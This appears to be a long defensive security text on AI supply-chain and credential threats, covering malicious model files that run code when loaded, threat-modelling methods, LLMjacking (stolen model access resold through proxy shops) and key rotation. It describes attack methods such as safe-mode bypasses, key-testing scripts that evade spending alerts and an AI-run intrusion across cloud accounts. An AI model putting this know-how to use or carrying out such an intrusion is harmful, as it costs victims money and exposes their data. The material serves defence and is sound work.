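An ordinary system prompt is not a secret in the way a password is, because it protects nothing, though companies often want to keep theirs private from competitors. It is also a poor place to store a secret, because it is included in every conversation and the model may repeat it. This applies to API keys and also to rules such as "give a refund to anyone who mentions the word heron", which makes "heron" a password. The company should remove both from the prompt and write the rest on the assumption that customers will eventually read it.

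### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can also run malicious code on the computer. Most machine-learning software uses Python, whose built-in pickle format saves objects from a program's memory. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and loading the file carries out those instructions, including any malicious ones. Other formats contain only numbers or a written description of the model's structure, and many developers regard them as safe.

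*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reviews five frameworks (libraries for building and running models) and five hubs (sites for sharing them). It also examines the code of Keras and Skops, two libraries with loading methods that their documentation presented as secure. It reports six previously unknown flaws, three in each library, all of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice.

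One Keras flaw shows why the format did not help. The file described the model in plain structured text, but that text could name an ordinary Python function in place of a model layer, and Keras would run it. Keras's developers restricted loading to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own, but the researchers got round this by misusing functions inside Keras. Google's security team told them it would no longer treat the library's "safe mode" as a security boundary, and added that "models are code". The developers of both libraries have since fixed the flaws.

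Hugging Face scans uploaded models. With its permission, the researchers uploaded their six exploits several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the sixth. None of its scanners supported the format of the two "Safe" files, so the label meant only that no scanner had reported a problem. The scanners also marked harmless models as "Unsafe" if they contained a certain kind of custom layer.

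People rely on such labels. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models. 44 of them worried about hidden code in a Keras script when safe mode was off, but only 8 did when it was on. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some models need custom loading code because the standard libraries do not support their design. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted the repositories that included such code on five hubs. They found about 45,000, including 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%). The code usually runs only if the user switches on an option to trust it. In online discussions the researchers read, many developers wrongly assumed that the option covered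 only descriptive data.

The researchers also ran four automatic checkers on the code. Each flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but few of the warnings point to an attack. One checker reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords. Many are probably false alarms, since it searches for variable names containing words like "token", which in language-model code usually means a piece of text. Most matches with malware signatures concerned harmless file types. The study therefore measures how many models could carry malicious code, but provides little evidence of how many do. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months.

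Code in a model file has the same access as the program that loads it. It can read keys in the program's memory and settings, and open any file the program can. On a cloud machine, it can often also query the instance metadata service, an internal address that supplies the machine's temporary credentials. One outgoing connection is then enough to send all of this to the attacker. Siddiq and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found pickle files that stole credentials.

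If the support assistant's application loaded a malicious model, code in the model could use the application's cloud identity to read the whole secret store, including the session-signing key. In the actual design, the inference platform loads the weights, so the code would run on the platform's machines instead. Stolen credentials can also start such an attack. In one of Siddiq and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account and uploads a modified version of a popular model. A single stolen publishing token could expose the keys of everyone who loads the new version.

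The safest way to open an unfamiliar model is in a separate environment with no credentials or network access. Another defence is to monitor what the model does. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) observed that loading or running a model normally involves only a few kinds of interaction with the operating system. They listed these interactions for each framework and stage, using 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and built a tool that flags anything else. For example, a model that opens a network connection while loading from a local disk is suspicious.

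In tests that included 77,974 real models and 31 demonstration exploits, the tool missed no attacks and raised no false alarms, which is much better than the scanners did. This result covers only attacks on the host computer, so a poisoned sorting model that puts the wrong tickets first would pass.

### Adapting the methods

Microsoft's 2019 supplement is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates the wide use of language models in products. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to assume that someone has compromised both the training data and its supplier, and list questions such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" They also compare most attacks to ones that security engineers already know. For example, they compare targeted poisoning to malware that stays on a computer and keeps feeding it bad data. They insist that conventional security matters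 more than ever, because the new attacks are easy without it.

Shostack objected that Microsoft's accompanying list of attacks had no diagram of the system under attack. Without one, as his X-ray example showed, a reader cannot tell what access the attacker needs. On Shostack + Friends Blog, he also questioned the supplement's advice to change how one views trust boundaries, arguing that a team only has to draw all of them, including those around its training data. He worried that long lists of review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modelling until just before launch.

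Shostack is right about the diagram, but a diagram would not have been enough. He does not expect analysts using STRIDE to think of fooling a classifier with tiny changes to an image unless they have special training. Analysts can learn from a list that such an attack exists, then use a diagram to work out who could carry it out.

STRIDE-AI, a 2021 method, starts from assets and borrows failure mode and effects analysis from engineering. For each asset, the analyst asks what it is for, how it could fail and what would follow. She then identifies the security property that each failure would violate and maps that property to a STRIDE category. The method redefines some of these properties. For example, training data is confidential if someone observing the model learns no more about any record than they would if a random record had replaced it.

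One trial of the method concerned a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at the stations sign their readings, which prevents an attacker from inserting false ones. But the company adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures do not protect them, and an attacker could still cause the model to be trained on wrong labels. An analyst who treated "training data" as a single signed item might have missed this.

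The same step works for the support assistant's past tickets.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the asset for? | Teaching the sorting model to recognise topics and urgency |
| How could it fail? | Some labels are wrong, or some tickets are fakes |
| Which property would that violate? | Integrity for wrong labels, authenticity for fake tickets |
| Which STRIDE category follows? | Tampering for wrong labels, spoofing for fake tickets |
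| How could it happen here? | An intruder edits labels in the ticket system, or a customer invents problems |

The assistant's data-flow diagram leaves out training data. The assistant opens tickets, and if the company trains the next sorting model on them, text typed into the chat window affects that model's weights. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the ticket system to the training job. An easy countermeasure is to limit how many tickets from any one customer go into the training set.

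Jaal and Bahsi criticise STRIDE-AI for using a non-standard diagram with no clear link to the threats, and consider failure analysis too complex for many security staff. Their 2025 case study applies ordinary STRIDE to a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to help doctors. They put most of their effort into the diagram, which shows data preparation, training, tuning and monitoring as separate processes.

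They also drew the collection of finished models as a data store. Some earlier studies had drawn the model as an external entity, for which STRIDE's rules leave out tampering and information disclosure. The support assistant's managed model is also an external entity, but its fine-tuned weights are in the company's own bucket, where both categories apply.

Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of the healthcare system. Even in these parts, most of the threats (10) were conventional, such as someone intercepting patients' data or replacing a model file. The other 8 were adversarial. Four experts from the researchers' professional networks agreed that the threats were relevant, but two remarked on the lack of insider threats. The researchers had no independent list to compare with theirs, so nobody knows how many threats they missed.

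Jaal and Bahsi left ranking out of their study. The solar power trial of STRIDE-AI did rank its threats, with an older scoring system that depends heavily on the rater's judgement. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automate this step for adversarial attacks. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it with a particular attacker in mind, such as a customer. For each attack, the software multiplies a feasibility score by the success rate of similar attacks in published research, which gives a likelihood. It then multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by 10. If copying the sorting model had a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 50% and an impact of 0.6, it would score 2.4 out of 10. An attack that needs confidence scores gets zero if the system never returns them. (The paper's printed formula for impact gives a lower number for worse harm, contrary to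 its own explanation, so it presumably contains a misprint.)

FRAME was tried on six real systems, including one that ranks product reviews for an online marketplace. The top threat to the ranking system, with a score of 5.98, was an attacker who submits many versions of a review and watches which ones rise. Training the model on manipulated reviews would reduce the score to 1.80.

Three experts rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, but they saw its rankings before giving their opinions, which probably made them more generous. The attack success rates may also be poor forecasts, because researchers tend to publish attacks that work and 56% of the publications in the dataset concern computer vision. FRAME's ranking also leaves out conventional threats, such as stolen API keys.

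### The current catalogues

MITRE ATLAS (2026), a catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, sorts attack techniques by the attacker's aim. The July 2026 version has 16 aims, including Credential Access. MITRE notes in that entry that intruders who use legitimate credentials are harder to detect.

Each technique in MITRE ATLAS has a maturity label. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting, according to ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate stronger evidence. The labels do not measure difficulty. Anyone can search a company's technical blog for clues, but that technique is only "Feasible", while collecting public models and data for use in an attack is "Realized".

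A team can also use the catalogue to compare attacks and find the steps they share. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that works without continuous human supervision, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, has a much shorter list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August and says it draws on thousands of real incidents. SC Media lists the ten risks in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act), supplier risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption (unlimited usage), misinformation, hidden context exposure, flaws in how an application stores and searches text for the model, and careless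 handling of the model's output.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first even though incident data for it is thin. According to Invicti, OWASP explains this by a "defense effect", which seems to mean that existing defences keep the count down. The count could also be low because victims don't notice the attacks or because attackers have easier options. The ranking is partly expert judgement, and a company should check which of the ten risks its service is exposed to before copying the ranking into its own threat model.

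None of the ten headings mentions stolen credentials. The list covers problems in applications that use language models, but a thief with a valid API key can run the model without using the application.

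## Theft of paid access to AI models

LLMjacking (from "large language model", or LLM) is the use of stolen or unprotected access to run AI models at someone else's expense. The thief runs their own prompts or those of paying customers, and the provider charges the victim. The thief may not want the victim's data or the model's weights.

The closest older crime is cryptojacking, mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. To earn more, a miner has to take over more machines or rent them in the victim's name. A model provider already has the machines running, and it answers as many requests as the account's limits allow. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's researchers, who contrast the gradual drain of cryptojacking with charges for stolen model access that spike within hours.

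Attackers can also use hijacked AI equipment for cryptojacking. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes attackers who took over AI gateways and used them to mine cryptocurrency. These gateways are servers that hold the keys to several model providers and pass requests on to them.

LLMjacking also differs from data theft because a key that can only run a model usually gives no access to stored documents or earlier conversations. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes stealing conversations and moving on to a company's internal systems. One break-in can lead to all of these, but revoking the key stops only the unauthorized use of the model.

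The overlap with model extraction is larger, since someone training a copy of a model needs many of its answers and may prefer not to pay for them. If they use stolen access, the account holder gets the bill and the model's developer loses some of its lead. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) notes that two of the platforms breached in October 2026 blamed attempts of this kind.

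### The market for stolen access

Providers charge for models by the token, so access has a known retail price. A thief who copies a customer list has to find someone who wants that particular list, but almost anyone who uses AI might buy discounted access to a model.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes shops called "transfer stations", many of which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. A customer buys credits and sends prompts to the shop's server. The server forwards each prompt using one of the real keys in its pool, returns the answer and deducts credits. The customer never sees a key, and if a victim revokes one, the server can keep using the others.

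Many buyers are ordinary developers who want a lower price, according to Unit 42. Some buyers live where the model's maker does not sell access, and others want bulk output to train their own models. Buyers also take a risk, because the seller can read their prompts and may secretly send those prompts to a worse model.

A few buyers want content that a provider would refuse to sell them. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes a group known as Storm-2139, which stole API keys from Microsoft's customers and used them to produce deepfakes and explicit images. A victim of such a group may have to explain why requests for this material came from its account.

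A key's value to a reseller depends mainly on how much the account can use per hour and how long the key works. Suppose the account's limits allow $4,000 of usage an hour at retail prices, buyers pay half the retail price, and the owner revokes the key after 30 hours. The key could bring in up to $60,000. If the owner revoked it after one hour, it could bring in at most $2,000. Fast revocation therefore reduces the victim's loss and makes stolen keys less valuable.

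Cohen and Fogel found a marketplace selling access at 40% to 60% below retail. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a much cheaper service, investigated by Google, that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Neither the service nor its customers had any reason to limit usage, and one victim was left with almost $1 million in model costs. The service would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so it probably made far less than the victim lost.

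The trade has become specialised. Google's researchers found that some groups break in and others run the resale servers, which the researchers call "LLM Mixers". Leaked keys are also plentiful. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of the 10,616 leaked keys the company retested in August 2026 still worked, though some may not have been able to run models.

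### The reported losses

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published in May 2024 for Sysdig, a cloud security company, was the first report of the crime. Thieves had taken cloud credentials from a web server with a known flaw and tried to run Claude models on Bedrock. Their software could check credentials for ten AI services. Brucato estimated that the crime could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, a figure that Cabra and others have repeated.

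The figure of $46,080 a day is a worst-case calculation, and no victim in that incident is known to have received such a bill. Brucato started from a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute for Claude 2 and an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, which comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Using the full limit all day in four of Amazon's regions would cost $46,080. The average price assumes equal amounts of input and output. Since output cost three times as much as input, the total would be $23,040 for input alone and $69,120 for output alone.

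Later in 2024, the news site CyberInsider reported that Sysdig had seen a tenfold rise in requests by July, with costs of over $100,000 a day. Most of the prompts were for role-playing, and some users came from countries such as Russia, where the large AI companies restrict access. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes a group that used stolen access keys that November to try to run models in several AWS environments.

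One of the best-documented thefts was from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Thieves stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used credits worth about $600,000. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reported that nobody noticed for weeks. METR was not paying for the tokens, so it did not lose the $600,000, and the lack of a bill may help explain the delay. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) adds that a later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data.

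The broadest account so far is *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had worked on several cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to Muncaster, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked access. The daily figure is no higher than the one cited in 2024, but it comes from charges Google observed.

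TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on one group that tried to create more keys and switch on more services in its victims' accounts, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. TechRadar also claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but nothing it quotes from Google supports this. Sugue notes that in several of Google's cases the victim had never switched on the model services, so a company can suffer LLMjacking even if it has no AI service of its own.

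Most of the people who publish on LLMjacking sell defences against it. Sysdig, Wiz, Palo Alto Networks, Google and Truffle Security all do, and Cabra is director of product marketing at Entro, which sells protection for keys. Their reports are still useful because they have records that hardly anyone else has. A bigger problem is that incident-response firms mostly see thefts serious enough for the victim to call for help. Read and McCarthy mention social media reports of people who lost hundreds or thousands of dollars after one of the October breaches, and such losses may be far more common than million-dollar ones.

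Even so, the large cases affect how a company should rank its threats. The support assistant's threat list included theft of the inference platform's key, but not the possibility that an attacker could use the application's cloud identity to run the more expensive managed model. If such an attack had a cost like METR's $600,000 and a guessed 5% chance of happening each year, the expected yearly loss would be $30,000. That would rank it fourth, just behind replacement of the application's code.

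### The cost of a call

Reports often give the number of calls (single requests to a model), but this is a poor guide to the bill. In one of Google's cases, thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Sugue does not give the cost of that case. If it was the same one that cost almost $1 million, each call cost about $2, but Sugue presents the two cases separately.

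Unit 42's figures suggest a much lower price. Unit 42 says transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day and cause hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. If both figures are daily, a typical call costs around a cent, and 500,000 calls would cost about $5,000.

The cost of a call depends heavily on its length. A sample log in Brucato's report shows a prompt of 16 tokens and a story of 300 tokens, which would have cost 0.7 cents at the Claude 2 prices of the time. Adding 50,000 tokens of documents or program code to the prompt would have raised the cost to 41 cents. A company should therefore monitor the number of tokens as well as the number of calls.

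### A theft from start to finish

Read and McCarthy give the most detailed record of a single theft, which they call Case A. Wiz, their employer, attributes the theft to one of the October platform breaches because that platform's servers had previously used the key heavily.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | One test request, during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations |
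| The following days | Between 14 and 120 small requests a day |
| Four days after the test | One request to each of many models, all successful except those to Claude Fable |
| A few hours later | A lookup of the account's quotas, then bulk use 22 seconds afterwards |
| The next 30 hours | About 800,000 calls, until someone disabled the key |

The small requests probably came from an automatic check that the key still worked. The same requests were made with a second stolen key, about a minute apart from those made with the first, which suggests that one program was checking a stock of keys. The record does not show why the thief waited four days, but the thief may have had more keys than customers.

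The bulk use averaged 7.4 calls a second. About 90% of the calls succeeded, producing roughly 720,000 answers, three quarters of them from Anthropic's Opus models. Read and McCarthy report no cost, but the answers would have cost about $7,000 at a cent each, or more than $100,000 at an average of 14 cents.

Amazon's usage limits hardly slowed the thief down. The key's permissions allowed requests that Amazon could route to any region. This spread the load, so only about 6% of calls hit a limit. Brucato's 2024 calculation had assumed that thieves would use several regions, and here the victim's settings let the thief do so without having to direct calls to each one.

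Read and McCarthy chose Case A as an example, so it can't be used to establish how long thieves usually wait. Unit 42 has handled cases in which, within minutes, a transfer station was using stolen keys to serve its customers.

### Experiments with bait

Researchers can also study theft by leaving keys or servers where thieves will find them. Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Cabra reports that the first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. Most attempts came from automated scripts, though some seemed to come from people using a browser. The thieves looked up what the account was spending and which models it could run, then tried hundreds of times to run models.

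Entro had set the keys' permissions so that all these attempts would fail. The experiment therefore shows how quickly strangers find a published key and what they want from it, but not how much they would have spent. Cabra does not give the number of keys, so the average may be based on only a few.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers holding fake AWS credentials that raise an alarm when anyone tries them. Over six days, what appeared to be a single operator took 53 of these credentials and tried each one on Bedrock within ten seconds of stealing it, requesting the cheapest generative model that Amazon sells.

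The ten seconds, Entro's 17 minutes and Wiz's 30 minutes are measured from different starting points. hrbrmstr measured from when the thief took the credential. Entro measured from when the key appeared in public, so its figure includes the time thieves needed to find the key. In Case A, the measurement starts at the time the breached platform gave for the theft. The results are consistent with most thieves testing a key as soon as they have it.

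Some thieves need no key, because many companies run open-weight models on servers that accept requests from anyone. Cohen and Fogel, of the security company Pillar Security, set up decoy servers of this kind and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They report an average of 972 sessions a day, which implies about 36 days of traffic. They describe a chain of three operators: one scans the internet for open servers, another tests what the servers can do, and a marketplace sells the access. The tests usually came two to eight hours after the scans.

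The session count is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one scanner can visit the same decoy many times and a decoy cannot show how many real servers are open. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel think that campaign was preparing to break into internal systems, so much of the total may not be LLMjacking.

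The owner of an open server usually pays for the machine by the hour and not by the token, so a stranger's prompts mostly slow down the owner's own users. The bill grows only if the system adds machines automatically when it gets busy. An open server has no key to revoke, so the owner has to start requiring one and close the server to the public internet. Cohen and Fogel expect a login requirement to stop opportunistic thieves, who can easily move on to another server.

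### Signs of misuse

The victim's cloud provider cannot easily recognise LLMjacking, because the thief's requests carry a valid credential. The victim can recognise it more easily, because it knows what its own programs normally do. The support assistant calls only one managed model, always from the same cloud account. If requests made under its identity call a different model, list the available models or look up the company's spending, something is wrong.

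| Sign | Where it appears | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A credential lists models or tries unfamiliar ones | Log of API calls | While the thief tests the credential |
| Someone switches on a model service or creates new keys | Log of API calls | Before or during bulk use |
| Requests fail because the account has reached its quota | Log of API calls, and errors in the company's own application | During bulk use |
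| Token counts jump | Usage figures or model log | During bulk use |
| Spending passes a set amount | Billing data | After the provider has added up the charges |

AWS logs API calls in CloudTrail. Each entry shows which identity made the request, when, from what address and for which model, but not the prompt or the answer. Bedrock can store those in a separate log, along with token counts, if the company using it sets this up. Brucato found that the thieves checked whether this log was on, and that the makers of one resale program promised not to use AWS keys with logging enabled. Turning the log on may therefore deter some thieves, but the company then has to protect the customer conversations stored in it.

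Simple alerts can catch much of the testing. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock discovery attempt by long term access key* is a ready-made rule that searches CloudTrail for long-term keys being used to find out which models an account has. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock console activity* looks for keys used to make requests that normally come only from a person using Amazon's website.

Rules like these go out of date. Brucato's sample rule from 2024 looks for rejected InvokeModel requests, because the thieves he observed sent deliberately invalid ones. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026), an October study from Datadog Security Labs, examined newer programs that test stolen AWS keys. Some send valid requests through another function, Converse, which Brucato's rule would miss. McCloskey advises defenders to monitor both functions.

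The newer tests also cost almost nothing. One program asks for an answer of at most four tokens, which would have cost about a hundredth of a cent even at the old Claude 2 prices. A charge that small will not trigger a spending alert, but the request still appears in the log. McCloskey worked mainly from the programs' code, so his study describes how they operate but does not measure how many companies they have harmed.

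### Time to respond

Spending alerts arrive late. Unit 42 explains that many providers let an account use unlimited tokens and add up the charges on a billing cycle, so the victim may learn of a theft only after the thief has used a huge number of tokens. A thief whose login has enough permissions can also remove billing limits and switch off alerts. Spending alerts are still useful because they catch misuse that every other rule has missed, but they should be the last line of defence.

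If a thief uses $100,000 worth of model access a day, the company loses about $4,200 an hour. If the company relies on billing data that is 12 hours old and then takes two hours to find and revoke the key, it loses about $58,000. If an alert on the log allows it to revoke the key within five minutes, it loses about $350.

The period an alert covers also matters. Suppose the support assistant never makes more than 500 calls an hour to its managed model. At the average rate in Case A, a thief would trigger an alert set at 2,000 calls an hour within five minutes, but an alert set at 50,000 calls a day would take nearly two hours to go off.

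For some attacks even five minutes is too long. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* documents an AI-run intrusion that made the calls in its title at about 400 a second. Nobody can react during such a burst, so the credential's permissions have to limit the damage. But the whole intrusion lasted 16 days, across eight identities in four accounts, so people had plenty of time to act on an alert. In Case A, the victim also had four days between the first test and the bulk use.

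A company can have software revoke a key automatically when an alert goes off. This is safest when the alert is for something the company's own programs never do, such as requesting a model they don't use. A sudden rise in traffic is more ambiguous, because it could come from a thief or from a thousand customers asking the company's assistant why their payments failed that morning. An attacker could also flood the assistant with questions so that the software revokes its key and the assistant stops working. When traffic rises, it would be better to lower the rate limit automatically and let a person decide whether to revoke the key.

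## Secrets for model endpoints, from issue to revocation

The harm a thief can do with a copied credential depends on the type of credential. Most API keys work from anywhere until someone revokes them. Other credentials expire within the hour or work only on the machine that holds them, and a company can often choose which type its programs use.

### Kinds of credential

A fixed API key is a bearer credential, meaning that it works for anyone who holds it. The program sends the whole key with every request, and the endpoint uses it to look up the account. Any system that reads the request along the way, such as a proxy or a logging system that records full requests, can therefore expose the key.

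On AWS, by contrast, a long-term access key has two parts, an ID that the program sends and a secret that it keeps to itself. The program computes a signature from the secret and the contents of the request, and AWS repeats the calculation to check that the results match. The signed request also includes the time, and AWS normally rejects it after a few minutes. Someone who copies the request can repeat it until then but can't change the prompt. Signing protects the secret in transit but not in storage. A thief who finds both parts in a settings file can sign new requests from anywhere, and the key has no expiry date.

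A short-lived token is usually a bearer credential too. A server issues it to a program that has proved its identity in some other way, and it expires automatically. Many are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short signed statements of who the holder is and when the token expires. An endpoint can quickly check the signature without contacting the issuer, but it may then keep accepting a token that should no longer work. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem at Hugging Face, where tokens for a hosted app remained valid after the app's name passed to a new owner.

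A credential bound to one machine relies on a private key that never leaves that machine, ideally held in a chip that uses the key without revealing it. The machine signs a fresh challenge each time it connects, so a thief can't use a recording of one connection to make another. An intruder who controls the machine can still use the credential there. If the private key is stored as an ordinary file, the intruder can also copy it and use the credential from other machines.

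| Credential | What it proves | Usual lifetime | Does a copy work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed API key | The sender knows the key | Until revocation, or an expiry date if it has one | Yes |
| Long-term cloud access key | The sender knows the secret part | Until revocation | Yes, with both parts |
| Signed request | The sender knew the secret when making this request | Minutes | Only to repeat the same request |
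| Short-lived token | An issuer recently recognised the holder | Minutes or hours | Yes, until it expires |
| Machine-bound key | The sender can use the private key on that machine | Until its certificate expires | No, if the private key cannot leave |

### What the providers offer

Amazon Bedrock accepts several of these. Programs originally called it with signed requests, and AWS added API keys in July 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock introduces API keys for streamlined development*, 2025). A short-term Bedrock key lasts for 12 hours or until the session that created it ends, whichever comes first. It has the same permissions as the identity that created it, and AWS limits it to one region. The key is technically a signed web address, according to AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock*, but programs send it as a bearer token. Anyone who copies the key can therefore send new prompts with it, which a copy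 of an ordinary signed request would not allow.

A long-term Bedrock key belongs to an IAM user and can last for 1, 5, 30, 90 or 365 days, a custom period of up to 36,600 days (about 100 years), or for ever. AWS's *API keys* recommends long-term keys only for exploration and short-term keys for production. The security company Wiz, in *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, called it surprising that AWS had created another long-term key after years of adding short-term alternatives. A key that opens only Bedrock gives a thief less access than an ordinary access key with broad permissions, but Bedrock is what an LLMjacking thief wants. Organisations can use IAM rules to limit how long these keys last or to forbid them.

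Whoever creates an Anthropic API key chooses when it expires, from three hours to never, and cannot change the date later. An organisation can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the "never" option. Anthropic's short-lived tokens, an alternative to fixed keys, became generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

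OpenAI's equivalent tokens last at most an hour. A program can obtain one with a certificate and private key, and must then also present an accepted certificate with each request. However, OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* specifies that the token isn't tied to a particular certificate. Someone who steals only the token can't use it, but an intruder on another of the customer's machines might be able to use it with that machine's valid certificate.

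For its Gemini developer API, Google is replacing "standard" keys, which identify only a project, with "auth" keys, each of which belongs to a service account. By default, auth keys give access only to the Gemini API, and Google says it quickly blocks any that its systems detect have leaked. An auth key is still a fixed string, so anyone who copies it can use it.

### The life of one key

The support assistant's key for its inference platform shows how a company can handle a fixed key when it has no better option. An administrator creates the key for the assistant alone, under a service account. If several programs shared it, the log would not show which one made a request, and revoking the key would stop them all.

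Many providers show a new key only once. The administrator should copy it straight into the secrets manager, without sending it to a colleague first. GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding leaked secrets, traces about 28% of incidents to collaboration tools such as Slack and Jira. People often paste keys there during an urgent repair, and the messages remain searchable long afterwards.

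A secrets manager is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form, checks who may read each one and records every read. It also lets the company replace a key in one place. An encrypted settings file offers far less control, since anyone who can decrypt it can read every secret in it without leaving a record.

Cloud secrets managers generally use envelope encryption. The secrets manager encrypts the platform key with a newly generated data key, and a separate key management service encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves that service. The secrets manager stores both encrypted keys together and erases the plain data key. When the application requests the platform key, the secrets manager sends the encrypted data key to the key management service, which decrypts it and sends it back. The secrets manager then decrypts the platform key and erases the plain data key again.

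Someone who steals a backup of the store can't read the secrets in it, because the master key is kept elsewhere. To replace the master key, the company only has to re-encrypt the short data keys, however much data they protect. But envelope encryption doesn't stop a thief who has the application's identity and requests a secret in the normal way, because the store decrypts secrets for any caller with permission.

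This leads to the problem of the first credential, sometimes called "secret zero". The application needs a credential to open the store and cannot keep that credential inside it. If a developer writes a password for the store into the application's code, a thief who reads the code can get all three of the assistant's stored secrets. Anthropic similarly warns that its short-lived tokens offer little protection if a program obtains them with a permanent key stored one step earlier. An identity from the cloud provider avoids the problem because nobody has to store it. The provider knows which machines it started for a customer and can give the programs on them an identity, as it does for the assistant.

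The key then has to reach the running program. The program can fetch it from the store, or the platform can put it in an environment variable, a setting that the program receives when it starts. An environment variable keeps the key out of the code, but every library in the program can read it, and a program that prints its settings after a crash will print the key too.

Gu and colleagues measured this kind of leak among apps on Hugging Face, which lets developers enter secrets separately from their code. About 133,000 apps used this feature, and the researchers' software flagged 936 that seemed to write these secrets to logs that other users could read. They checked 500 of these apps by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 in total. That is only about one in 750 of the apps that used the feature, but the developers of the leaking apps had followed the official instructions.

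#### Rotation without downtime

Rotation means replacing a working key with a new one, so that any copies of the old key that the company doesn't know about stop working. If an administrator revokes the old key first, the assistant can't reach its sorting model until it has the new one. Both keys therefore have to be valid during the switch, and AWS allows two long-term Bedrock keys per user for this reason.

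The assistant reads its secrets when it starts, so copies that are already running keep using the old key after a new one is saved in the store. The administrator creates the second key, saves it and restarts the copies one at a time. She then watches the platform's log until no requests use the old key. If some continue, they come from a forgotten program or a thief, and she has to find out which. Once they stop, she disables the old key, waits long enough for any monthly job that still uses it to fail, and deletes it. Anthropic's controls suit this procedure because disabling a key is reversible and deleting it is permanent.

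#### Revocation after a theft

Google's checklist for a leaked key follows the same order as a rotation: create a new key, update the application, then disable the old key. This avoids downtime, but a thief can keep using the old key until the last step. The support assistant can work without its sorting model for an hour, so its administrator should revoke a stolen key before replacing it. Google's order makes more sense for a key that the whole business depends on and that nobody has misused yet.

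Short-lived credentials can be harder to cancel than fixed keys. AWS has no option to delete a short-term Bedrock key, so the company has to end the session that created the key or deny the identity behind it the right to use such keys, which may stop other programs too. OpenAI doesn't check certificate revocation lists when it exchanges a certificate for a token, so a company that loses a certificate has to block it in its OpenAI settings as well as revoke it.

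Charges may keep rising even after a quick response. CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* describes a Japanese company that paused the Gemini API after noticing about $44,000 in charges, but the total still rose to about $128,000 by late the next day. CloudSEK, a security company that took the case from public forum posts, blames delays in both enforcement and billing. Billing delays alone might explain most of the rise, because Google's cost figures were about 30 hours behind in another case CloudSEK describes.

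Many developers remove a leaked key from a website without revoking it. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the front pages of about ten million websites for working credentials and emailed the owners, recommending that they revoke the credentials as well as remove them. Over the next two weeks, the number of credentials still on the sites fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Removing a key from a page does not disable copies saved in web archives or by thieves. Some of the exposed keys may have given access to very little, but only the owners could know that.

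### What a shorter lifetime saves

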